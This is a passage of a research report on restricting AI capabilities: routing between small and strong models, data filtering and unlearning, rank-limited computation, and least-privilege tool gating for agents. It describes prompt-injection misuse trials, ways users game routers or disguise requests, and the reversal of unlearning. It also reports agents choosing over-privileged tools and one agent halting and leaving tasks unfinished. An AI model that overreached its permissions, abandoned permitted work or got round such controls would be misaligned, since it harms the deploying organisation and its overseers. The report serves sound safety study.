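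One objection to using small models is that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better. The NVIDIA researchers reply that developers can train a small model for its task and let it spend more computation on each answer. They add that agents break complex problems into simple steps, so a small model rarely needs broad understanding. But something has to break the problem down correctly, and in one of the paper's designs a large model directs the small ones.

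Another objection is that a specialised model may not save money. A provider can keep one large model busy with requests from many customers, whereas a bank's specialised model may be idle for much of the day. The researchers agree that the objection is valid and say the answer depends on the case. Their efficiency figures compare individual models, so they don't measure how much a whole agent would save. Siraj and Barbati found that small models can waste energy on long tasks.

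*NVIDIA Likes Small Language Models* reports that, in the paper's case studies, small models could take over an estimated 40–70% of the language-model calls in three open-source agents, leaving the rest to the large model. NVIDIA has since said that it would reserve large models for work where their general abilities are indispensable. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, a 2025 survey, also makes small models the default. Its exceptions include complex reasoning and safety-critical judgement, so some of the most consequential decisions would still go to the large model.

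### A worked example

Suppose the bank's staff send 1,000 requests to an assistant. The small model can do 800 of them and fails the other 200. The strong model gets 99% of the 800 easy requests right and 90% of the 200 hard ones. The router leaves 10% of the hard requests with the small model and sends 15% of the easy ones to the strong model.

| Requests | Answered by | Number | Expected right answers |
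|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, not escalated | Small model | 680 | 680 |
| Easy, needlessly escalated | Strong model | 120 | 118.8 |
| Hard, escalated | Strong model | 180 | 162 |
| Hard, missed | Small model | 20 | 0 |
| All | | 1,000 | 960.8 |

Overall accuracy is 96.1%, and 30% of the requests go to the strong model. The small model alone would get 80% right, and the strong model alone would get 97.2% right. If the bank sent a random 30% of requests to the strong model, accuracy would be 85.2%.

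Lowering the threshold α reduces missed escalations but increases needless ones, and raising it does the opposite. If a lower α cut missed escalations to 2% but raised needless ones to 40%, the strong model would receive 52% of requests and accuracy would rise to 97.3%. That is slightly higher than the strong model's accuracy alone, because the strong model gets a few of the easy requests wrong. If a higher α raised missed escalations to 25% and cut needless ones to 5%, the strong model would receive 19% of requests and accuracy would fall to 93.5%.

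The loss is larger if the requests are steps in an agent's task. The original router's success rate is 1.1 percentage points below the strong model's on each step. Over 20 independent steps, the gap grows to 12 points, with the router completing 45% of tasks and the strong model alone completing 57%.

### What stepping down costs at current prices

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index and reports each model's average cost per task. The figures below come from two of its publications, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

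| Model, at its highest effort setting | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember (Meta) | 36 | $0.14 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 44 | $6.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 65 | $26.54 |

Using Ember instead of Wonder loses 8 points and cuts the cost to a fiftieth. Using Ember instead of Fable 5.2 loses 29 points and cuts the cost to about 1/190. If the 1,000 requests in the worked example cost as much as these benchmark tasks, sending them all to Fable would cost $26,540. Routing them between Ember and Fable would cost about $8,060, including about $3,200 for needless escalations. The router would give 11 fewer right answers than Fable alone, so the bank would save about $1,650 for each right answer it lost. That saving is worthwhile if an error costs the bank $50, but not if it costs $5,000.

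The index is an average, and the loss on a particular kind of work can be much smaller or larger. Meta AI Research's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends Ember for "the work agents repeat all day", such as tool calls and extraction. Artificial Analysis found that Ember and Wonder both scored 68.1% on AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows, so using Ember instead of Wonder would lose nothing on that test. Meta AI Research gives Ember only 37.8 on what appears to be the same test. The two organizations may have counted partly finished work differently. On a separate test of computer use, Meta reports 69.5 with partial credit and 33.8 without it. Scores without partial credit are more relevant to a bank that needs finished workflows.

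Ember is weakest on factual knowledge. On one test, it answered 21.1% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 64%, so it was wrong on at most 15%. A cascade can conveniently escalate the requests that the small model declines, but on questions like these, it would escalate almost two-thirds of them.

Many users may rarely need the strongest model. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but thinks that for most purposes it won't be appreciably better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This is one person's impression. A user who follows his advice is routing requests by hand.

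### Routing as a safety measure

FrugalGPT and RouteLLM were attempts to get good answers for less money, and the newer benchmarks also score quality and cost. None of these measures distinguishes a hard mathematics problem from an equally hard request to break into a computer, so a router trained on them will send both to the strong model.

This matters because dangerous requests may also be the hard ones. Suppose 10 of the bank's 1,000 requests could lead to serious harm if a strong model carried them out. If these vary in difficulty as much as the rest, the router in the worked example sends about three of them to the strong model. If all ten are hard, it sends nine. In that case, the bank would have cut its use of the strong model by 70% overall, but by only 10% for dangerous requests.

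Routing helps more with accidents that could happen on any request, because the strong model handles fewer requests. The small model handles the rest, so total harm could still rise if it misbehaves much more often than the strong model.

Routing also requires keeping the strong model available. A malicious employee or an intruder using a stolen account could still reach it, and a fault in the router could send it requests by mistake. A bank that deployed only the small model would avoid these risks. If only the strong model could cause a very large loss, routing gives up much of the benefit of using a weaker one.

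Users can also influence which model is chosen. RouteLLM's routers choose based only on the text of the request, so someone who wants the strong model could add a difficult-looking problem to a simple question. With a cascade like BudgetMLAgent's, they could ask for output that the small model tends to format badly. Most people who did this would only want a better answer, but the same methods would work for someone who wanted the strong model's more dangerous abilities.

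Anthropic has used routing in the opposite direction, sending some risky requests to a weaker model. When a request to Claude Fable 5 triggers a safety flag, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that developers who reach Fable 5 through their own software get a refusal unless they switch this fallback on. The flag covers questions about biology and chemistry. Which requests are restricted depends on what the model could do with them. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that biology and chemistry questions don't trigger the fallback in Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those areas, but requests for offensive hacking do.

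Such a fallback will sometimes give legitimate users a weaker answer to a harmless question. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but found that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in its own index, which tests economically useful work.

The bank could combine the two kinds of routing by sending a request to the strong model only if it is hard and has not been flagged as unsafe. If flagging caught 90% of dangerous requests, about one of the ten in the example would reach the strong model, rather than nine. It would have to catch that share even when people deliberately disguise their requests, so testing it on ordinary requests would not be enough.

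## Removing unneeded capabilities from a model

Routing leaves the strong model with all its abilities, including ones the bank never uses. Another approach is to keep one strong model and remove the abilities its work doesn't require. An assistant that reads contracts and checks loan applications doesn't need to be able to break into a computer.

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this capability control and argue that developers should treat it as a goal separate from alignment. Whether an aligned model should answer a question often depends on the context, and people exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. Capability control instead sets limits that apply in every context. Developers can impose these limits at three points.

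| Where the developer intervenes | Methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filtering, selecting or generating the text a model learns from | The developer has to find nearly all the relevant text, and must retrain the model if it fails |
| Weights (the numbers a model learns) | Training the model to refuse, unlearning, editing specific facts | Further training can reverse the change |
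| Deployed system | Standing instructions, filters on requests and answers, monitors | The model keeps the ability |

Siddiqui and colleagues also distinguish suppressing an ability from removing it. A model trained to refuse questions about explosives may still contain the answers. Only removal makes the model less capable. A model can fail a test for either reason, and current tests often miss suppressed abilities.

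Most of these methods remove capabilities on a list, whereas capability minimisation would remove everything the task doesn't need. A bank's assistant, for example, would lose most of its ability in chemistry, poetry and chess. In practice, developers mainly remove abilities they consider dangerous, so the resulting model still has many that its task doesn't need.

### Filtering the training data

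O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model stays ignorant of a subject if it never reads about it. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered out text related to biological weapons. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a list that another language model had compiled from papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data.
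2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and rejected those it judged to be about the unwanted subject.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and rejected every document with two or more terms. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in the final part, which used more specialised text. A milder version used the classifier in the final part and removed 5.0% of the documents there. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

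To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. Each question has four answers, so random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and the researchers found no loss of performance in unrelated subjects.

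The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing subject. They withstood up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had added protection after training. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the original training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the filtered models would withstand much more training.

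The method depends on finding almost all of the relevant text. If a million documents teach an ability and the filter removes 99% of them, the model still trains on the other 10,000. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to trace an ability reliably to the documents that produce it. A capable model might also infer the missing facts from the basic knowledge that remains. The 6.9-billion-parameter models provide little evidence about this, because O'Brien and colleagues didn't train them to compete with the best models of their size, let alone with the strongest models available.

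Removing more text isn't always an option, since the same knowledge of viruses is useful for making both vaccines and pathogens. A model without virology would serve a bank just as well, but it would be less useful to a hospital.

Filtering also affects only what the model learned in training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. So a model that can search the web may find what its developer removed, although the user could often have found it without the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers could give approved researchers a version connected to a database of the removed knowledge, while keeping that knowledge from everyone else.

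### The Kimi K3.1 Pro case

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI applied data filtering to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion parameters. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, which would let anyone run or modify the model and make it impossible to recall. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's hacking ability had risen steadily during training, although Moonshot hadn't set out to teach it. The company traced the increase to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

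Moonshot then tested whether the model could write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux, with up to three attempts per task. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

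The new training therefore added 57 points, and removing the security material eliminated less than 10 of them, or about a sixth. The test may understate the effect of the removal, because the unfiltered version was near the maximum score and had three attempts at each task. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the single-attempt success rates would be about 54% for the unfiltered version and 43% for the released model. Even then, the released model would be far better at hacking than K3.

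The most likely explanation is that hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code, finding errors and persisting through a long task. If so, a developer that keeps those skills will also keep most of the hacking ability, and hacking would be a high-risk domain by Mateusz's definition.

The comparison with K3 can't show that this explanation is correct, because more than the security data changed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more computation used in its later training. The filter might also have missed relevant material. Because K3.1 Pro started from K3, it also kept whatever K3 had already learned about security.

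The comparison between 90.5% and 81% is better controlled. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes the unfiltered model as a similar version without the risk-reduction measures, so most of the 9.5-point difference probably comes from the removal. But one pair of models can't show how much the result would vary if Moonshot repeated the training. A developer who wanted to find out how much general programming practice improves hacking would have to train several models from the same starting point with equal computation, change only the amounts of security and programming material, and test each model on ordinary programming too. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, but measuring how much the removal reduced its programming ability would require the unfiltered version's score on the same test.

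K3 is a reason not to assume that hacking ability always keeps pace with general ability. The British and American government institutes that test AI models had K3 attempt a simulated attack on a company network. In results published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may explain the gap. If those outputs contained little about hacking, K3 would have had less chance to learn it.

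Moonshot aimed only to avoid publishing a model that was better at hacking than any before it. It reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7% of the same tasks, so the removal moved K3.1 Pro from above that model to below it. The least-capable-model rule would require a larger reduction, because a customer who needs help with spreadsheets doesn't need a model that can solve 81% of those tasks.

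### Unlearning

Developers can also try to remove an ability after training. In unlearning, they collect a forget set of examples of the unwanted ability and a retain set of material the model should still handle well. They then adjust the weights to worsen performance on the forget set while preserving it on the retain set. This is much cheaper than training a new model, and Siddiqui and colleagues note that it can work even when developers have found only some of the relevant examples.

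O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods of this kind. Circuit breaking adds small trainable adjustments to several layers of the network. Training pushes the network's internal response to harmful text in a direction unrelated to its original response and keeps its response to harmless text the same.

At first, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. It did slightly better on the ordinary multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder version. Unlike filtering, it also made the models do poorly when the prompt contained the answer.

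But the circuit-broken models quickly regained the unwanted knowledge after further training on encyclopedia text unrelated to dangerous biology, while the filtered models didn't. A bank that adapts a circuit-broken model to its own documents could therefore undo the protection by accident. O'Brien and colleagues report that further training could also consistently undo earlier protections within several hundred steps. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that many unlearning methods leave traces of an ability, which can return by accident or be deliberately restored.

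Filtering and circuit breaking together gave the best overall results, although no combination withstood every attack O'Brien and colleagues tried. They also trained the models on false facts about the subject, but this didn't improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess.

Critics argue that removal is futile because knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove one part without harming the rest. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that perfect removal is difficult but reply that making an ability hard to recover would still stop most people, who have limited resources. Their reply is more convincing for a hosted model, which users can query but can't retrain. The company running the model should still retest for the removed ability after every round of training.

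### Distilling a narrow model

A developer can copy only the useful abilities of a strong model into a new model, instead of removing the unneeded ones from the original. In distillation, a "teacher" model answers a chosen set of requests and a "student" model learns to imitate the answers. If all the requests are about invoices, distillation gives the student no training in chemistry or hacking. Distillation is closer to capability minimisation than filtering is, because the developer chooses what to include instead of listing everything to exclude.

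The student's starting point affects how narrow the resulting model is. A student that starts with random weights learns only from the developer's material, but it has to learn ordinary language from that material too. Developers therefore usually start from a small model already trained on a large part of the internet, as in the recipe from NVIDIA's researchers, which trains small models on an agent's logged requests. The resulting model may be excellent at processing invoices and still have most of the abilities it started with. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that such additional training rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" that makes them look different.

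The evidence on whether removed abilities return after distillation is limited. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 proof of concept in which Lee and colleagues distilled models on filtered data so that a suppressed ability would stay suppressed. Those models had at most 500 million parameters, and a narrow model that does a bank's work would probably need to be larger. Lee and colleagues also tested their models with no more than 500 steps of further training, while O'Brien and colleagues' own test was 20 times as long.

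### Limiting the computation available to each request

The methods so far change a model once, for every user. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba and colleagues try to restrict one model by different amounts for different requests. They borrow the idea of least privilege from computer security but apply it inside the model. A model's privilege is the set of internal computations it can reach while answering. Their system has three parts:

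1. A monitor collects signals about the request x, such as its apparent risk, the model's uncertainty or the user's role.
2. An allocator turns those signals, s(x), into a privilege setting, g(x) = φ(s(x)), where φ is the decision rule.
3. An enforcer restricts the model's computation to that setting, then restores it for the next request.

In this notation, with E for an average, the optimisation problem described earlier is:

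> minimise E[g(x)] over φ, subject to E[score] ≥ u₀.

The enforcer works on weight matrices, the tables of numbers with which each layer transforms its input. Rauba and colleagues rewrite a matrix W as a sum of simple terms and use only the first g of them:

> W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g,

where each b is a column of numbers and each a is a row. The setting g caps the matrix's rank, which is the number of independent directions its output can take.

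Suppose a matrix has two inputs, two outputs and two terms. The first term adds the first input to both outputs. The second term adds the second input to the first output and subtracts it from the second output. With both terms, inputs of 3 and 1 give outputs of 4 and 2. With only the first term, they give 3 and 3. Both outputs then always equal the first input, so the matrix passes on no information about the second input. No wording of the request can change this while g stays at 1.

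Each higher setting includes all the terms of the lower ones, so the set of possible outputs of each matrix can grow but not shrink as g rises. This doesn't prove that the whole model gets better at every task, because many layers change at once. Rauba and colleagues therefore test whether it does by experiment.

Dropping terms from a finished model ruins its performance, because it learned to use all of them together. Rauba and colleagues avoid this with extra training. At each step, they measure the model's error at full rank and at one lower rank chosen at random, then adjust the weights to reduce both. After this training, models predicted ordinary text almost as well at most lower ranks as at full rank.

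### What the allocation experiments found

Rauba and colleagues tested the system on three small models with up to about a billion parameters. The models had to judge whether brackets were balanced, whether one string of letters was longer than another, and whether a string contained a given sequence. The researchers could make each task harder, for example by lengthening the strings. They compared five allocation rules, some of which used a target accuracy of 80%, 90% or 95%. The table gives the results for the sequence task, averaged across these targets.

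| Allocation rule | Qwen2.5-0.5B: accuracy | Qwen: average rank | Llama-3.2-1B: accuracy | Llama: average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always full rank | 100% | 896 | 100% | 2,048 |
| Always lowest rank | 78% | 56 | 97% | 128 |
| One fixed rank that meets the target | 93% | 299 | 97% | 128 |
| Raise the rank step by step while uncertain | 90% | 178 | 97% | 128 |
| Jump to full rank if uncertain | 90% | 353 | 98% | 135 |

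For Qwen, raising the rank step by step used only 20% of the full rank on average. It kept easy requests at low rank, whereas a single fixed rank had to be high enough for harder ones too. The stepwise approach lowered accuracy by 10 points and required extra computation, since the model had to process uncertain requests again at each new rank. Jumping straight to full rank needs at most two passes but uses about twice as much privilege.

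The Llama results show why average rank is a poor measure of capability. At its lowest setting, a sixteenth of the full rank, the model still got 97% right. An auditor who saw a bank had cut its model's privilege by 94% might think the model had lost most of its abilities, though on this task it had lost almost none. Rauba and colleagues themselves call rank a proxy.

These rules also share a weakness with routing, because they give more privilege to requests that are hard for the model, including dangerous ones. The design lets the monitor use a user's role or the risk of a request, but in the experiments it used only the prompt.

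### Whether lower rank removes a chosen ability

Lowering the rank throughout the model mostly degrades overall performance. Across the three tasks, accuracy fell first on the hardest examples and stayed near its original level for longer on easy ones. This helps limit a model's overall ability, but a bank couldn't use it to remove the model's chemistry ability and keep its accounting ability. Rauba and colleagues say there is no reason to expect one rank to correspond to one ability.

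To remove a particular subject, they set the rank of each part of the network separately. They first lowered the rank of one part at a time and tested the model on biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. Most of these changes had little effect, but a few clearly lowered the score in only some subjects. Further reductions affected more subjects.

They then searched for combinations of up to nine changes that would lower the chosen subjects and spare the rest. The search gave each combination a score:

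> average accuracy on kept subjects − 2 × average accuracy on suppressed subjects − 100 × (each kept subject's loss beyond one point).

Suppose one more change would lower chemistry and physics by three points each. The drop in chemistry adds 0.06 to the score, but the penalty for physics subtracts 2, so the search rejects the change. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, Rauba and colleagues found combinations that lowered chemistry alone, or chemistry and biology together, with little loss in the other subjects.

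So selective suppression is possible in at least one small model. But the search protects only the subjects that are measured. A bank would need to include in the search contract reading, arithmetic and every other skill it relies on, or it might lose one without noticing. It should also retest the chosen combination on new questions, in case the combination did well by luck. And a model that scores lower on chemistry questions may still be able to help with some dangerous tasks involving chemistry.

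Rauba and colleagues also tested whether low rank removes an ability or only hides it, using Pythia-1B and the bracket task. They told the model to write a poem about the moon instead of answering. At ranks of 512 and above, it stopped giving correct answers, but a simple program could still read them from its internal activity. At ranks of 64 and below, the program did little better than chance, and so did the model when asked normally. This is good evidence that the ability was no longer available at those ranks. But the lowest rank in the allocation experiments was 128, and at that rank Pythia still got 87% of bracket questions right. The researchers didn't run this test on the suppressed chemistry and biology, so those abilities might only be hidden.

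The full weights remain on the server whatever the rank, because the system has to restore them when another request needs more privilege. The limit therefore holds only if users can't change g or get the allocator to raise it. It could protect a model that a bank hosts for its staff, but not one whose weights anyone can download.

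## Limiting an agent's tools and permissions

A company can also reduce the harm a model's mistakes can do by restricting what the model may do, without making it worse at its work. A model that can write a deletion command still can't delete a file if the software around it has no way to run the command. This applies least privilege, the security principle behind the least-capable-model rule, to agents. If an online shop's refund assistant can pay at most $200 per request and handle at most 50 requests a day, wrong refunds can cost the shop no more than $10,000 a day, however capable the model is.

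The 2026 Singapore Consensus puts least privilege first among ten principles for managing agents. It says that an agent should have only the capabilities, mainly tools and access, that its current task and context require, and that these should change as the task does. An agent that needs more access should get explicit authorisation for it instead of using broad permissions granted at the start.

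| Who | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Agent developers | Tie permissions to the current task, not to the agent's permanent identity; check access before each tool runs; limit how often the agent can call tools |
| Deployers, such as the bank | Fit the limits to their own setting; require fresh authorisation for anything outside them; keep the agent from having excessive access to the machine it runs on |
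| Cloud platforms | Provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks |

Whoever controls the product is responsible for keeping the agent isolated, so a bank that installs an open-source agent on its own machines takes on much of that work.

### Working out what a task needs

These duties assume that someone can tell which permissions a task needs. Sometimes this is easy. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of fixing a failing test, which shouldn't give a coding agent write access to the pipeline, the automated system that checks and releases software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that in more open-ended work, the estimate can be too narrow for the agent to finish, or so broad that the agent keeps authority it doesn't need.

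*PRISM* (2026) presents a method for finding the minimum permissions an agent needs, which is to remove tools and test whether the agent can still complete the task. The bank tested its scorecard in a similar way, by simplifying it until performance fell below the requirement. PRISM then groups the necessary permissions into roles, and a router uses each new task's description to assign it a role before the agent starts work. Like any router, it could assign the wrong role to a task unlike the earlier ones. The evaluation covered 325 tasks and 160 tools.

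### Showing a risky tool only when the task needs it

Iyer and Babu's method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, decides at every step which tools an agent can see. It relies on a written contract for each tool, with these main parts:

- preconditions, the facts that must hold before the tool can run, such as that a draft exists;
- effects, the facts that hold afterwards, such as that the email has gone out;
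- a risk level, which is low for reading, medium for changes the user can reverse, and high for actions that are irreversible, visible to outsiders or move money;
- required authorisations, such as confirmation of the recipient.

Before each action, the software does the following:

1. It looks for chains of tools that lead from the current facts to the goal and picks the one with the lowest score.
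2. It takes the tools on that chain that could run next.
3. It hides any medium-risk or high-risk tool that lacks a required authorisation.
4. If no tool remains, it shows the least risky tool that could supply the missing authorisation. If there is no such tool, it stops and asks for human help.

The score of a chain is

> number of steps + λ × total risk,

where a low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. Suppose an agent can reach its goal in two steps, one of them high-risk, or in four low-risk steps. The short chain scores 2 + 4λ and the long one scores 4. With λ at 0.25, the software picks the short chain (3 against 4). With λ at 2, the default, it picks the long one (4 against 10).

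Suppose a user asks for a summary of Dana's email about the budget. The agent has to search for the message, read it and summarise it. None of these steps involves sending or deleting anything, so the system never gives the agent tools for doing so, and the agent can't use them even if something in the message misleads it. If the user asks the agent to write and send Dana a reply, the steps are search, read, draft and send. The system provides the sending tool only at the last step, once it has confirmed the recipient.

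### What the tests found

Iyer and Babu built a benchmark with 182 tasks and 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before the agent was authorised to use it. They also ran 240 trials in which the agent read material designed to make it misuse a risky tool. Their first agent was a simple program that always complied if it could see the tool, so no real model could do worse.

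| Tools the agent could see | Risky tools visible per step | Misuse attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the request's keywords | 2.7 | 100% |
| All that could run at that moment | 1.5 | 75% |
| Only those needed next, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% |
| Those chosen by Risk-Aware Causal Gating | 0.18 | 0% |

The program completed every task under all five methods. Keyword matching hid nine-tenths of the risky tools but stopped no attempts, so the number of visible tools is a poor measure of safety.

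Iyer and Babu then repeated the last two comparisons with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's much smaller Nova 2 Lite. For every model, 25% of attempts succeeded when the filter ignored risk and none succeeded with gating. All seven completed every task that required an authorised risky action. Gating used about 17% more tokens.

The identical results reflect the benchmark's design more than the models' behavior. The 25% figure matches the share of tasks (20 of 80) in which Iyer and Babu had included a risky shortcut, and the test forced models to choose a tool where the hosting service allowed it. The experiment confirms that a model can't call a tool it doesn't have. We don't yet know whether the contracts would be accurate enough in a real office, because Iyer and Babu wrote all the tasks and haven't tried the method on an independent benchmark.

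The guarantee also requires that authorisations come only from the user, a verification tool or a check by the system itself. In the email example, the confirmed recipient has to come from verified data about the message, not from its text, which anyone could have written. When Iyer and Babu let untrusted content supply authorisations, the success rate of misuse went back up to 25%.

The software must also reject calls to hidden tools. Some products already hide tools, though not step by step. In the coding agent OpenCode, denying a tool removes it from the model's view, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026). *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex had no switch for turning off one of its editing tools. The study had to tell the model not to use the tool, which the paper notes doesn't guarantee compliance.

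### When the right and wrong actions use the same tool

Hiding tools doesn't help if the agent needs the same tool that could do the damage. In an example from *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The agent has to change payment 7 from 1,100 to 1,200, but it could use the same tool to redirect payment 6, a music subscription, to a stranger. A limit based only on the tool's name has to allow both changes or neither.

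*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends setting limits at five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool it chose, what the call contains (such as the recipient and amount), how much data the tool returns, and how much authority one agent can pass to another. Risk-Aware Causal Gating covers the first two. Iyer and Babu say that it doesn't prevent a wrong recipient or amount once the agent is authorised to use the tool.

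Sharma and colleagues measure how much unneeded authority a set of limits leaves open. They present it with calls that the task doesn't require and weight each call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. Then

> leakage = weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all the unneeded calls offered.

Suppose the bank tests its limits with nine harmless reads and one payment, for a total weight of 36. Leakage is 75% if the limits block all the reads but allow the payment, and 25% if they block only the payment. Blocking everything would bring leakage to zero, so Sharma and colleagues also measure the share of necessary calls that get through.

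In a 97-task test of five systems for limiting agents, two systems had almost the same leakage, but agents completed 37 percentage points more of the tasks under the slightly stricter one. So tighter limits don't always mean less finished work, and a bank can't tell how tight its limits are from how much work its agents finish.

### How often agents use more power than they need

Even with good limits, an agent often has several permitted ways to do a task. It might change an employee's manager through the personnel system, which checks and records the change, or write directly to the employee database. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested such choices in 544 simulated scenarios. Each offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, but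 a second call would have worked. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made agents less careful. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, in 13 after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two.

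A bank that chose a weaker model for safety might therefore get an agent that uses its permissions more freely. The evidence is uneven, though. Yang and colleagues report a rate of 55.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reports only 12.9% for the same model and scenarios. In the second study, the model often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist instead of a powerful one.

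Estimates also vary when there are no errors. Parkinson and colleagues found that two Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 6–8% of scenarios when every tool worked the first time. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of agents handling email, online shopping and files, found much more overreach in ordinary use. Agents stayed within the least privilege from start to finish on fewer than 15% of its requests, according to Li and Zhao's *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026). Li and Zhao suggest that the broad tool is often easier to call because narrow tools require more details, such as which folder to search.

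### What reduces overreach

General safety training did little to reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues trained two models to refuse harmful requests, which cut their scores for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5% and from 41.9% to 6.7%. But the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training aimed directly at these choices worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% on scenarios not used in training, with almost no loss on general tests.

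Parkinson and colleagues tried two simpler measures. One instructed the models to use the fewest permissions necessary and to retry a failed tool before turning to a more powerful one. The other labeled each tool with its type of access and a privilege score from 1 to 10. The table shows how often five of their eight models used a powerful tool too early and, in the last column, how often they used one at any point.

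| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both | Any use, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 3.3% |

With both measures, Kimi K2.5 almost never used a powerful tool too early, but it still used one in 57% of scenarios. It usually tried each ordinary tool once and then gave up on them, although any of them would have worked on a second call. Labels alone also mostly delayed the use of powerful tools, so a bank that looked only at early use would greatly overestimate their effect.

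A restrained agent can also leave its work unfinished. With neither measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually reported the errors and stopped. The instruction raised this to 32.0%. Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as an easy addition to enforced limits, not a replacement for them.

### When the permissions of several agents combine

Reviewing each agent's permissions separately can miss what several agents can do together. In a bank, one agent might write credit summaries and pay out approved loans, while another reads the summaries and approves the loans. Neither agent can both approve a loan and pay it out, but the first agent's summaries can influence which loans the second approves, and the first then pays out those loans.

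Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a check for such combinations. The analyst begins by arranging the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments, teams and individual files or accounts. The distance between two actions on different resources is

> d = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the lowest branch containing both resources (0 for the whole company) and F is between 1 and 2, depending on how sensitive they are. With F at 1.75, the distance is 0.05 for two teams in the same department, 0.22 for two departments in the same division and 0.875 for two divisions.

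The analyst then draws a link from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if they can exchange messages. Links count only if the agents' actions are far enough apart to reach a threshold chosen by the company. Following the links shows which other agents' actions each agent might be able to influence. Parisel calls these, together with the agent's own actions, its effective autonomy. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

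- No agent's effective autonomy contains two actions further apart than a set limit.
- The company has explicitly authorised every link.
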